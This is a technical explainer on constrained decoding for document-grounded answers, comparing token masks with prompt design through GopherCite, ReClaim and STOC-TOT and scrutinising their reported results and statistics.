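# Constrained decoding for answers grounded in supplied documents, compared with prompt design

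## How a model writes an answer, and where grounding can be imposed

Constrained decoding limits what text a language model can produce as it writes. A user may supply a contract or some search results, ask a question, and want an answer based only on that material, which is usually called evidence, whether it consists of whole documents or single facts. Language models often add things the evidence does not contain, and constrained decoding can be used to forbid text from outside it. Prompt design, the other common remedy, acts earlier, through instructions and solved examples given to the model with the question.

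### One token at a time

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Decoding turns these probabilities into text by choosing a token and appending it, after which the model computes the probabilities again. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) starts with the simplest method, greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is chosen about three times in ten.

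Answering a question is the same operation. In an example from a Stanford University textbook chapter, the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and breaks off where the answer should start. Once "Charles" stands there, the most probable next token is "Darwin". The probability of a whole answer is the product of its steps. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the answer,

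$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written.

The evidence is part of the prompt text, and this loop has no separate step for looking facts up. The evidence can affect the answer only by changing the probabilities of the next token, which also depend on what the model learned in training.

### When training and document disagree

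Researchers study this competition by giving a model text that contradicts what it has memorised. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 openly available models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. On average, the models answered with the memorised capital about 30% of the time. Larger models answered from memory more often, partly because some small models had never stored the facts. Every model followed the document more often when a fluent passage elaborated the false claim. Rewording the question changed the results by up to 95 percentage points in the paper's detailed results, although the abstract gives a maximum of 80.

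Stronger commercial models appear to follow the supplied text far more often on a test this simple. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) placed one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the conversation already contained the model's own earlier answer, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's rate in that condition was 71.0% on the best-known facts.

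Those documents were only one sentence long. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used longer passages and told the models to rely only on them. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted the model's stored knowledge with an implausible claim than when the two agreed, the widest gap among the six models. So a capable model will usually follow a clear statement in a document, but it is more likely to fall back on its training when the fact is famous or the document's claim seems wrong.

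Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this, because on most questions the document and the training data support the same answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, edited one decisive fact in scientific papers and asked the same questions again. Qwen3-4B, a small model, kept its old answer on 20.1% of the questions it had first answered correctly. They then trained it by on-policy distillation, in which a larger model supervises the small one's own attempts token by token. Accuracy on the unedited papers, the usual measure, rose from 49.0% to 52.4%, but the share of questions on which the model kept its old answer also rose, to 35.8%.

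Longer answers give a model more room to add material that is not in the documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the FACTS suite's grounding test, which pairs documents of up to 32,000 tokens with an instruction to use only the document. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed on 74.2% of the prompts. The test also fails answers too vague to be useful, so the failed answers did not necessarily contain invented material. The graders were language models, and they matched human raters on only about three quarters of a check set. The scores date from December 2025, and newer models have replaced those at the top.

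### Grounded, verbatim, correct

An answer is grounded if the evidence supports every claim in it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test a claim by putting "According to" and the name of the source in front of it and asking whether a reader would agree. Their example is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. "According to the paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out" passes, though the paragraph never mentions his age. The grading rules in *RankJudge* (2026) likewise accept paraphrases and reasonable inferences.

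A standard that requires support for every claim in an answer is hard to meet. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) reports figures for four systems that answer questions from stored conversations. An AI judge found support for 89.6% to 93.3% of individual claims, but only 62.2% to 82.3% of answers had support for every claim.

Verbatim means matching the evidence character for character, and correct means true of the world. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately don't test for correctness. They test what the source supports, whether or not the source is right. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that an answer can be grounded without being correct, or the reverse.

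An invented example shows how the three differ. The evidence is one line from a logbook: "Engineers replaced the pump in 1998 and inspected it in 2004." The question is when they replaced it. In this case, the logbook is wrong and the replacement took place in 1999.

- "Six years before the inspection" is grounded. It copies no passage of the logbook, and it is false, since the true gap was five years.
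- "2004" is verbatim. As an answer to this question it is also false, and the logbook gives it no support.
- "1999" is correct, and the logbook contains neither the date nor any support for it. An answer like this may well come from training, which is how *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) reads correct answers to questions that the supplied text cannot settle.

The two commonest automatic scores measure none of these properties directly. Exact match is the share of outputs identical to a reference answer or passage. F1, in question answering, gives partial credit for shared words. Precision $p$ is the fraction of the output's words that also occur in the reference, recall $r$ is the fraction of the reference's words that occur in the output, and

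$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

If the logbook is accurate, as before, the right answer is 1998. When the reference is "1998" and the model writes "in 1998", exact match is zero and F1 is 0.67 ($p = 0.5$, $r = 1$). The partial credit seems fair. But when the reference is "Engineers replaced the pump in 1998" and the model writes "Engineers replaced the pump in 2004", five of the six words agree and F1 is 0.83, so the wrong answer scores higher than the right one. F1 is therefore a poor guide wherever a single date or name decides whether an answer is correct, while exact match gives no credit to good paraphrases.

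### Masking

A mask is a rule that sets the probability of disallowed tokens to zero at a decoding step. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, describe the machinery. Before each choice, a checking program takes the text so far and tries every token in the vocabulary as its continuation. Tokens that would break the rule get a zero. The surviving probabilities no longer add up to one, so the decoder divides each by the sum of what is left. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula, which in the notation above is

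$$P_C(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[y_t \in A_t]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{v \in A_t} P(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

$A_t$ is the set of allowed tokens, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one for a token in that set and zero for any other.

In the pump example, suppose the model gives 2001 a probability of 0.50, 1998 0.30, and 2004 0.15, and spreads the last 0.05 over tokens that do not occur in the logbook. 2001 may rank first because it belongs to another pump in the training data, or because it is common in such sentences. A mask that allows only tokens from the logbook removes 2001 and the other 0.05. The remaining probabilities sum to 0.45, and dividing by that sum gives 0.30/0.45 for 1998 and 0.15/0.45 for 2004.

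| Next token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1998 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 2004 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Everything else | 0.05 | 0 |

With the mask, greedy decoding writes 1998 instead of the invented 2001. Sampling no longer produces 2001 either, but it now gives the inspection date, which is printed in the logbook but wrong, one time in three, up from about one in seven. The mask checks only whether a token is allowed, not which of the two remaining years answers the question.

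Nguyen and colleagues prove in general that a mask never lowers the probability of a correct answer it allows. The probability of a complete allowed answer under the mask equals its old probability divided by the product of the sums $Z_t$ at each step, and none of those sums exceeds one. They also tested this on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several names, holding the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed. A mask that enforced the format and validity of the final answer raised average exact-match accuracy by roughly three to six points in each of six small models.

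The theorem's condition is as important as the theorem itself. If the question had been how many years passed between replacement and inspection, the answer "six" would be grounded and correct, but a mask built from the logbook's words would block it.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the sum, here 0.45, the feasible mass. The smaller it is, the more the mask reshapes the choice among the tokens that remain. The example is simplified because it treats a year as one token. According to *Date Fragments* (2025), Llama 3 and the GPT models typically split dates into three-digit pieces, while Qwen and Gemma split them into single digits. A real mask therefore works on fragments of a date, and Li, Li and Li (2025) point out in *AdapTrack* that masking piece by piece can distort the odds between allowed answers.

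Masks for grounding differ in what they allow. A word-list constraint is a mask that allows any word occurring in the evidence, in any order. A span constraint is a mask that allows only continuous passages of the evidence. A soft constraint changes the probabilities in favour of the evidence without forbidding anything.

The two masks give different results for full sentences. The word list allows "Engineers replaced the pump in 2004" because every word in it appears in the logbook. The span constraint blocks the sentence because those words never appear there as one continuous passage. The span constraint has no advantage for a one-word answer such as "2004", since a single word from the logbook is also a continuous passage.

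*Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a soft constraint that penalizes tokens outside a chosen set and becomes a mask when the penalty is infinite. If the decoder divided the probability of every token outside the logbook by five, the probability of 1998 would rise to 0.54 and that of 2001 would fall to 0.18. The decoder would still produce the invented date, 2001, in almost one sample out of five, but it could also produce an answer such as "six" when the question called for it.

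### What a prompt can change

Instructions and examples are part of $x$, so they alter the probabilities the model computes before any mask is applied. An in-context example is a solved case placed in the prompt to show the model what is wanted, such as a short passage about a bridge, a question about when it opened, and the date exactly as the passage gives it. The example makes a similar continuation more likely without changing the model's stored parameters, and the size of the effect depends on which example is used. Nguyen and colleagues found that examples helped models keep to an answer pattern but did little for their reasoning.

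An instruction can have a very large effect, even without a mask. Jeripity Venkata took 100 of the questions with false documents and changed only the instruction. All five models gave the document's answer in essentially every case when told to use only the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge with the same document still supplied.

But the models in the FACTS test also had such an instruction, as did GPT-5.2 when it lost 31 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decode-Time Grammars* why no wording can close the gap completely. Prompting can make an unwanted token unlikely, but the decoder can still choose it unless a mask removes it from the options. They stress that their guarantee covers only what the decoder can emit, so a permitted answer may still be wrong. Maninger and colleagues found that, in generated code that calls web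 services, adding the relevant documentation to the prompt reduced invented elements, while masking eliminated illegal addresses and arguments.

For the pump question, however, a prompt can shift probability between the dates that a mask allows, which the mask itself cannot do. Suppose a well-chosen example raises 1998 to 0.80 and leaves 2001 at 0.10, 2004 at 0.07 and everything else at 0.03. Without a mask, sampling still produces the invented date, 2001, one time in ten. With both the example and the mask, 2001 is ruled out, 1998 has a probability of 0.92, and 2004 has 0.08, down from 0.33 with the mask alone.

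## GopherCite: an answer followed by a quotation that must be exact

A mask on the whole answer would block "six" as the number of years between the pump's replacement and its inspection. GopherCite, an early system from the AI laboratory DeepMind, applies a mask to only part of its output. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system answers in free text and then quotes a passage from a web page in support. It runs on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and takes its evidence from a Google search for the user's question.

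### The format and the mask

Every response is one string containing a claim, the title of a document and a quotation, in that order. Fixed punctuation opens and closes each part, so a program can tell which part the model is writing. For the pump question, the claim could be "Six years", the title "Pump logbook" and the quotation "Engineers replaced the pump in 1998 and inspected it in 2004."

A finite-state machine operates the mask. This is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves to another when a particular symbol appears. GopherCite's machine has seven states, which come down to these rules:

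1. Before and during the claim, the model may write any token.
2. When the claim closes, the model must open a title.
3. The title must exactly match that of one of the supplied documents.
4. When the title closes, the model must open a quotation.
5. Inside the quotation, the next token must continue the current passage, end the quotation, or begin a new passage from the documents.
6. When the quotation closes, the model may again write any token, including the start of another claim.

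Allowing the model to begin a new passage weakens the guarantee. The researchers' examples in Gopher's prompt join separate passages with an ellipsis, as in "The balance sheet [...] best demonstrates the basic accounting equation". Under the same rule, the model could quote the logbook as "Engineers replaced the pump in [...] 2004", which is false even though both passages are genuine. Menick and colleagues don't mention a separator when they describe the machine. If the model could jump between passages without one, the rule would be little stricter than a word-list constraint.

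The mask was also a prototype. During later training, the researchers still had to penalize malformed responses, wrong titles and quotations that did not match the source.

### Why the order matters

Because the model writes from left to right, the claim comes before any evidence for it. With $q$ for the question, $c$ for the documents, $a$ for the answer and $e$ for the quoted evidence,

$$P(a, e \mid q, c) = P(a \mid q, c)\,P(e \mid a, q, c).$$

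The mask acts only on the second factor. If the model has given the invented replacement date, 2001, it must still quote something from the logbook, and nothing there supports the date. In a similar failure reported in the paper, GopherCite was asked on which day the pubs ran dry in a poem called "9-3". It answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted four lines of the poem, none of which contains a date. Raters found the answer plausible but unsupported.

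Menick and colleagues put the answer before the quotation so that they could compute the probability of an answer without its evidence, and so that they could supply a claim and have the model continue with a quotation for it. But the quoted passage may have played no part in producing the answer, and they do not try to guarantee that it did.

### From exact quotations to useful ones

To get training data, the researchers put a few examples in Gopher's prompt and generated tens of thousands of candidate responses. They turned the mask on at this stage because Gopher had trouble copying text exactly, especially long passages. Paid raters picked out the good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned Gopher on 5,151 of them, adjusting its parameters to make such responses more likely.

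This took only 60 training steps. Afterwards, without the mask, the largest model produced perfect quotations on held-out data about 75% of the time; the mask was there to prevent errors in the rest. Longer training might have raised that figure, but the researchers stopped early to keep the model close to the original Gopher.

Constrained decoding could not ensure that the quoted passage supported the claim, however. The researchers therefore trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs of responses. This smaller language model predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Like the raters, it receives the quotation but not the rest of the document. The researchers used its scores to train GopherCite further by reinforcement learning and to pick the best of up to 64 candidate responses to a question.

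### What the raters found

Raters judged whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and supported (the quotation and the title were enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). At least three people were to rate each response, and the majority decided. The questions came from Natural Questions, which has short factual questions with answers from Wikipedia, and ELI5, which has requests for explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The table gives the percentage of responses that were both plausible and supported, with the paper's 90% confidence intervals.

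| System | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first response | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 36.4 ± 7.2 |
| With reinforcement learning, first response | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 46.3 ± 7.5 |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0 ± 6.1 | 57.9 ± 7.4 |
| With reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8 ± 6.7 | 66.9 ± 7.0 |
| Human answer and evidence | 83.5 ± 5.7 | none |

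The best results, 80% and 67%, depended heavily on choosing among candidate responses. On Natural Questions, the same fine-tuned model went from 50.4% with its first response to 80.0% with the best of 64. A mask does not contribute to such a gain, because it constrains all 64 responses in the same way.

Both figures probably overstate GopherCite's performance somewhat. Menick and colleagues chose 64 candidates for one collection and 16 for the other after comparing results for different numbers. For ELI5, they also kept only questions whose top Reddit answer linked to a source, and they acknowledge that such questions are more likely to have an answer that a quotation can support.

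### Declining to answer

GopherCite's abstention method uses the same reward model. The system takes its best response and returns it only if

$$r(q, a, e) \ge \tau,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\tau$ is a threshold that the operator sets once for all questions. Below the threshold the output is "I don't know". A higher threshold means fewer answers and, if the scores are any good, better ones.

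Using the reward model's scores to decide which questions to decline clearly improved the results. When the system attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its responses on Natural Questions were plausible and supported, as were more than 80% on ELI5. The reward model also identified weak responses better than the generator's own probabilities did. But 70% of the 115 Natural Questions items is only about 80, and by the paper's formula, a 90% rate on that many has an interval of about 5.5 points either way. The 90% also exceeds the human score of 83.5%, but the human answers covered every question. Menick and colleagues left for future work a comparison with people who may also decline.

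### The two prompted baselines

For ELI5, the researchers also tested two versions of Gopher without fine-tuning, both using in-context examples and search results. One version wrote an answer and its quotation in GopherCite's format, with the mask on. Raters found 20.7% (± 6.1) of its responses plausible and supported. The other version wrote only an answer, and a program then searched the page for the run of sentences closest to that answer by ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Raters found 42.1% (± 7.4) of this version's responses plausible and supported.

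The evidence was verbatim in both cases, because a program that copies sentences from a page cannot misquote them. So exact quotation doesn't require a mask, and here the simpler method of matching afterwards scored twice as high. This is possibly because a model that has seen only a few examples often starts its quotation in the wrong place, and the mask then holds it to that passage, whereas matching afterwards can compare every passage on the page with the finished answer.

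The experiment can't confirm this, because the two versions differed in several other ways:

- The matching version had eight attempts, each with a different search result. The researchers kept the one with the second-highest overlap, a rule they chose because it earned the best ratings on development data. They describe no such selection for the masked version.
- The program always took two sentences more than the answer contained, while the masked model decided for itself how much to quote. Longer evidence has more chance of containing the support.
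- The prompts differed, and so did the answers. Selecting by overlap also favours answers that stay close to the wording of the page, which are easier to support.

In a separate comparison, raters chose between the top Reddit answer and each system's response, with its claim and evidence merged into one text. They preferred the masked version's response 30.4% of the time and the matching version's 35.8%, with overlapping intervals. The gap is much smaller here, which fits the idea that the two versions differed more in their evidence than in their answers, though preference is a looser measure.

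The researchers ran a cleaner test on Natural Questions, though without a masked version, by holding the answers fixed and changing only the evidence. Raters accepted 3.5% of the human answers when paired with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, 19.1% with the article's first sentence, and 51.3% with the sentence closest in vocabulary to the question and answer. They accepted 83.5% with the annotators' own evidence, usually a whole paragraph. All four kinds of evidence were verbatim. Matching by shared words finds adequate support only about half the time, even when the answer is known to be right, so it hardly solves the problem either.

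### Supported and false

The researchers also ran GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters found 59.3% of its responses plausible and supported. When raters compared the answers with a list of trusted ones, only 22.2% were both true and informative, about the same as the 21.2% for ordinary Gopher. The share of truthful answers, informative or not, fell from 31.0% for Gopher to 22.4% for GopherCite. This may be partly because TruthfulQA counts "I don't know" as truthful, and GopherCite, used here without its threshold, almost always gave an answer.

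When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and cited the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Menick and colleagues conclude that a supported claim can still be false, and they trace part of the problem to the answer-and-quotation format. Probably no web page states that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow, so the system can find a quotation for the false answer but not for the true one.

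The raters were arguably too lenient in judging the "wings" answer to be supported. "According to the page, drinking Red Bull gives you wings" should fail the test of Rashkin and colleagues, because the page only reports a slogan. Judging support more strictly would remove such cases, but it would not help when the source is wrong, as with the faulty logbook.

### Evidence before claim

ReClaim, a later method presented in *Ground Every Sentence* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reverses GopherCite's order. It copies one or more sentences from the evidence, writes a claim based on them, and repeats the two steps until the answer is complete. The mask for the copying step is a prefix tree, in which sentences that begin with the same tokens share a branch until they diverge. The model can only move along the branches and must finish any sentence it starts, so it cannot splice half of one sentence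 onto half of another.

ReClaim uses two fine-tuned models. The first selects sentences using the question and all the passages. The second writes the claims and receives only the sentences and claims produced so far. Xia and colleagues used an automatic entailment model to check whether the copied sentences supported each claim. With Llama 3 8B, a small open model, about 90% of claims passed this check on each of three question sets. Only 68% to 70% passed when a single fine-tuned model selected the sentences and wrote the claims with the question and all the passages available throughout. Both versions used the same mask, so the gain must have come from splitting the task between two models and training them separately.

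With three in-context examples and no mask, 72% to 78% of the copied text matched the source, which is close to Gopher's 75%. With the mask, all of the copied text matched.

ReClaim was less accurate than a Llama model of the same size prompted to cite whole passages. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, ReClaim included 14.0% of the key points and the Llama model included 20.2%. The difference was smaller on the other two sets. ReClaim's responses were also more than twice as long, because the model has to write out its evidence.

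### Masking and matching compared again

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a fair test of the comparison that GopherCite's baselines left open. It used GopherCite's order of claim, document and quotation, and tested three methods on the same two small models. The first relied on the prompt alone, and the second added a mask. The third let the model quote freely, then replaced each quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document if the two shared enough words. The scores below measure, out of 100, how much the quoted text overlapped with the passages marked as correct evidence.

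| Model and question set | Prompt only | Mask | Matched afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ASQA | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, BioASQ | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, ExpertQA | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ASQA | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, BioASQ | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ExpertQA | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Matching scored higher than masking in all six rows, though the difference in one is negligible. Both usually beat prompting by a wide margin, but on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, Gemma did best with the prompt alone.

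However, the masked system was handicapped by how it handled failures. When the format or the quotation failed, it discarded the response and started again with more randomness, up to three times, and then refused to answer. In the paper's example, writing "responsive" where the source has "responsible" is enough to trigger a restart. The simpler masks described earlier never restart. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the masked system refused 56.6% of the time and the matching system 41.7%, while the prompted models almost never refused. The three methods therefore did not answer the same questions, and the result is better evidence about this implementation than about masks in general.

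In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four other question sets. They found a trade-off between how much of an answer had citations and how many of the citations were correct. For both approaches, citation quality depended mainly on document retrieval.

Stronger models now need much less help with exact copying. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models, decoding without a mask, to answer 222 questions about clinical guidelines and attach an exact quotation to every claim. Eleven of the models did so for more than 90% of their claims. The check on the quotations tolerated differences such as capital letters and ellipses. Every quotation from Claude Opus 5 passed, compared with 69% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

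Rates of support were much lower. As judged by a language model, the quotations fully supported 75.6% of GPT-5.4's claims and only 37.1% of Claude Opus 5's. The others fell short mostly because the quotations covered only part of the claim. The same guideline sections usually contained the missing support. When Zhang and colleagues searched them for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose to 85.1%.

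## STOC-TOT: answers built only from words in the evidence

GopherCite and ReClaim constrain only the quotations and leave the model free to word its own claims. A mask can also limit the wording of the answer. *STOC-TOT* (Bi, Hajialigol and colleagues, 2024) applies this to multi-hop questions, which take facts from several documents to answer. In the paper's opening example, the question is which film Chris Tucker made with the actor who received an honorary Academy Award in 2016. The model must first identify the actor as Jackie Chan and then look for the film.

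STOC-TOT is short for "stochastic tree-of-thought". Tree-of-thought prompting is an earlier method in which a model develops several lines of reasoning side by side instead of committing to one.

### Sub-questions and path probabilities

STOC-TOT builds its tree by prompting the same model repeatedly, for at most five rounds. Each round goes as follows:

1. The model proposes sub-questions, and each one starts a branch. For the film question, one of them would ask who received the award.
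2. The model checks whether a sub-question merely repeats the question above it. If it does, that branch stops growing.
3. The model picks out relevant evidence and answers the sub-question, using only words from a fixed bank.
4. The model estimates the probability that this branch leads to the right answer. The prompt asks it to consider whether the sub-question is clear, whether the reasoning so far is coherent, and whether the evidence fully supports the answer.

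Each answered sub-question feeds into the next round, until the branches end in answers to the original question. The system then multiplies the estimates along each path,

$$p_{\text{final}} = \prod_i p_i,$$

and returns the answer with the highest product. These estimates are numbers that the model writes when asked for a probability. They aren't the token probabilities used in decoding, and nothing ensures that answers rated 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Multiplication also favours short paths. Three steps rated 0.9 come to 0.73, about the same as two steps rated 0.85.

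All this prompting is slow. Bi and colleagues list running time as a limitation of the system, and it kept them from testing their largest Llama model on one of the two question sets.

### A mask for Llama, an instruction for GPT

The bank holds the words of the evidence, except stop words (very common words such as "the", "in" and "to"). The paper describes the bank as also including the words of the question in some passages but not in others.

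Anyone can download the Llama models and change how they decode, so the researchers could apply the bank as a real word-list constraint. A small program edits the model's raw score for each token before the scores become probabilities. A token with score $s$ gets a probability proportional to $e^s$, so a score of minus infinity gives a probability of zero.

The researchers had no access to the decoding of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which run on OpenAI's servers, so they put the question, the evidence and the bank into the prompt and asked for a direct answer "using words only from the vocabulary bank, without any explanations". The paper calls this "prompt-based constrained decoding", but it doesn't constrain decoding, since the models can still generate any token.

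The Llama version may also have a gap. Bi and colleagues state the rule in terms of words, but a mask acts on tokens, and they don't explain how they treat words that take several tokens. If the program allows every token that occurs in any word of the bank, the model could combine those tokens into words that aren't in the bank. In the pump example, a model that splits years into three digits and one would have the pieces 199, 8, 200 and 4, and could write 1994 or 2008. A model that splits years into single digits could even write 2001, the invented date that the mask should exclude, because 1998 and 2004 together contain 2, 0 and 1. A prefix tree like ReClaim's, built from words instead of sentences, would prevent this.

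### Scores with and without the word list

The researchers drew 200 questions at random from each of two multi-hop sets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The evidence for each question mixed the necessary passages with irrelevant ones. The table gives exact match for the whole system without and with the word list, and how many extra questions the difference represents.

| Model | Word list applied by | HotpotQA, without → with (%) | Extra correct | MuSiQue, without → with (%) | Extra correct |
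|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Instruction | 40.5 → 45.5 | 10 | 24.0 → 26.5 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | Instruction | 59.5 → 62.0 | 5 | 38.5 → 42.0 | 7 |
| Llama 2 13B | Mask | 31.0 → 31.0 | 0 | 11.5 → 11.5 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Mask | 40.5 → 43.0 | 5 | Not run | – |
| Llama 3 8B | Mask | 32.0 → 33.0 | 2 | 14.0 → 14.5 | 1 |

The largest gain, ten questions, came from an instruction. Over both sets, the GPT models, which had the instruction, answered 27 more questions correctly in 800 attempts, while the Llama models, which had the real mask, answered eight more in 1,000. Llama 2 13B had the same exact match and F1 scores with and without the mask on both sets, so the mask probably changed very few of its answers.

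The word list accounts for only part of STOC-TOT's advantage over ordinary tree-of-thought prompting. On HotpotQA, GPT-4 scored 55.0% with the ordinary method, 59.5% with STOC-TOT's tree, and 62.0% with the word list added. GPT-3.5 gained 4.0 points from the new tree and another 5.0 from the word list.

It is unclear why an instruction should help more than a mask. The GPT prompt includes instructions to answer directly without explanations, as well as to use listed words, and an answer with any superfluous word fails exact match. Shorter answers could therefore raise the score without being better grounded. Bi and colleagues don't give the prompt they used without the word list, so it is unclear whether that prompt also included an instruction to be brief. If brevity were the whole explanation, F1 should rise less than exact match, because it already gave partial credit to the longer answers.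 That happened with GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, where F1 rose by 2.7 points and exact match by 5.0. But GPT-4's F1 rose slightly more than its exact match on both datasets.

The researchers conclude that the word bank makes the model much more grounded. They didn't measure this, since neither exact match nor F1 compares answers with the evidence, and the paper doesn't report how often the GPT models used words outside the bank. Its examples suggest that GPT-4 did so freely. GPT-4 answered "1969 to 1974" when asked for a president's years in office, and "siri remote and devices with netsupport manager software" when asked what else could control a certain program. The words "to", "and" and "with" should not have been in the bank, because standard lists of stop words include them.

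The remaining errors support the same conclusion. Only 25% of the GPT models' errors were unfinished reasoning or answers to an intermediate step. The rest were wrong answers or right answers worded differently from the reference, the two problems the word list was supposed to reduce.

### How far 200 questions can settle it

For a score $p$ on $n$ questions, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

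GPT-3.5's HotpotQA scores of 45.5% and 40.5% therefore have margins of error of ±6.9 and ±6.8 points. If the two runs had used different questions, the 5.0-point gain would have had a margin of error of ±9.7 points.

The runs used the same 200 questions, however, so the margin depends on how many answers changed. If the word list turned $b$ wrong answers into right ones and $c$ right answers into wrong ones, the gain is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

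$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Here $b-c$ is 10. If GPT-3.5 gained 10 questions and lost none, the result is 5.0 ± 3.0 points, and the improvement is very likely real. If it gained 25 and lost 15, the result is 5.0 ± 6.2 points, which could easily be chance. The paper gives only the totals, so either case is possible.

The smaller gains are weaker evidence still. Even if GPT-4 gained five HotpotQA questions and lost none, the most favourable case, the result would miss the usual 5% standard, because five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time. The same applies to Llama 2 70B. No score fell in any of the nine comparisons, which is some reason to think that the word list helps a little. But the nine results are not independent, because all the models answered the same questions.

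### Comparison and bridge examples

Bi and colleagues also varied the in-context examples. HotpotQA has two types of question. A comparison question compares two things, such as "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?" A bridge question depends on something the model has to identify first, like the award-winning actor. They ran STOC-TOT with only a comparison example in the prompt, and again with only a bridge example.

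Of the 200 questions, 34 were comparison questions and 166 were bridge questions. The paper reports percentages, which convert to these numbers of correct answers:

| Model | Comparison questions (of 34): comparison example | Comparison questions (of 34): bridge example | Bridge questions (of 166): comparison example | Bridge questions (of 166): bridge example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20 | 19 | 68 | 72 |
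| GPT-4 | 26 | 25 | 95 | 98 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 | 12 | 53 | 54 |
| Llama 2 70B | 20 | 19 | 68 | 70 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 14 | 56 | 58 |

GPT-4 scored 76.5% on comparison questions with the matching example and 73.5% without it, a difference of one question in 34. Each of the other four models also changed by one question, possibly the same one each time. Performance was better with the matching example in all ten comparisons, so the researchers may well be right that it helps. They describe the effect as small, and with counts this small it is hard to distinguish from no effect.

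GPT-4's difference of one question here and five with the word list doesn't show that the constraint matters more than the examples, because the two tests made different comparisons. The researchers tested the system with and without the word list, but they only compared one type of example with the other. They therefore measured how much a mismatched example hurts, but never tested whether having examples helps at all. The examples and the word list also act at different stages, since the examples show the model how to split a question into sub-questions, while the word list affects how it words the answers. For the GPT models, both are just text in a prompt, so even a clear difference between their effects would not be evidence about masks.

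Other results show how unstable such small differences are. The main results appear to come from a prompt with one example of each type. With that prompt, Llama 3 8B got 66 HotpotQA questions right, but it got 71 or 72 right when the prompt had only one example, depending on the type. This unexplained difference of five or six questions is larger than the mask's gain of two for the same model. It could be due to the shorter prompt or to chance, since the researchers decoded with some randomness.

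### Reversed, missing and forbidden words

If the evidence contains "A sued B", a word list also permits "B sued A". Bi and colleagues don't discuss this case. The one possible safeguard in their system is a step in which the model judges whether the evidence supports each answer, but this relies on the same model that made the mistake to detect it. Their experiments hardly test for this problem, because most answers in such question sets are short phrases like names and dates.

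Removing stop words from the word bank blocks some correct answers. Two of the reference answers in the paper are "1969 until 1974" and "Las Vegas Strip in Paradise". Standard lists of stop words include "until" and "in", so a Llama model with the mask as described couldn't write either answer, and the closest version it could write would fail exact match. It also couldn't name the band The Who, since both words would be missing from the bank.

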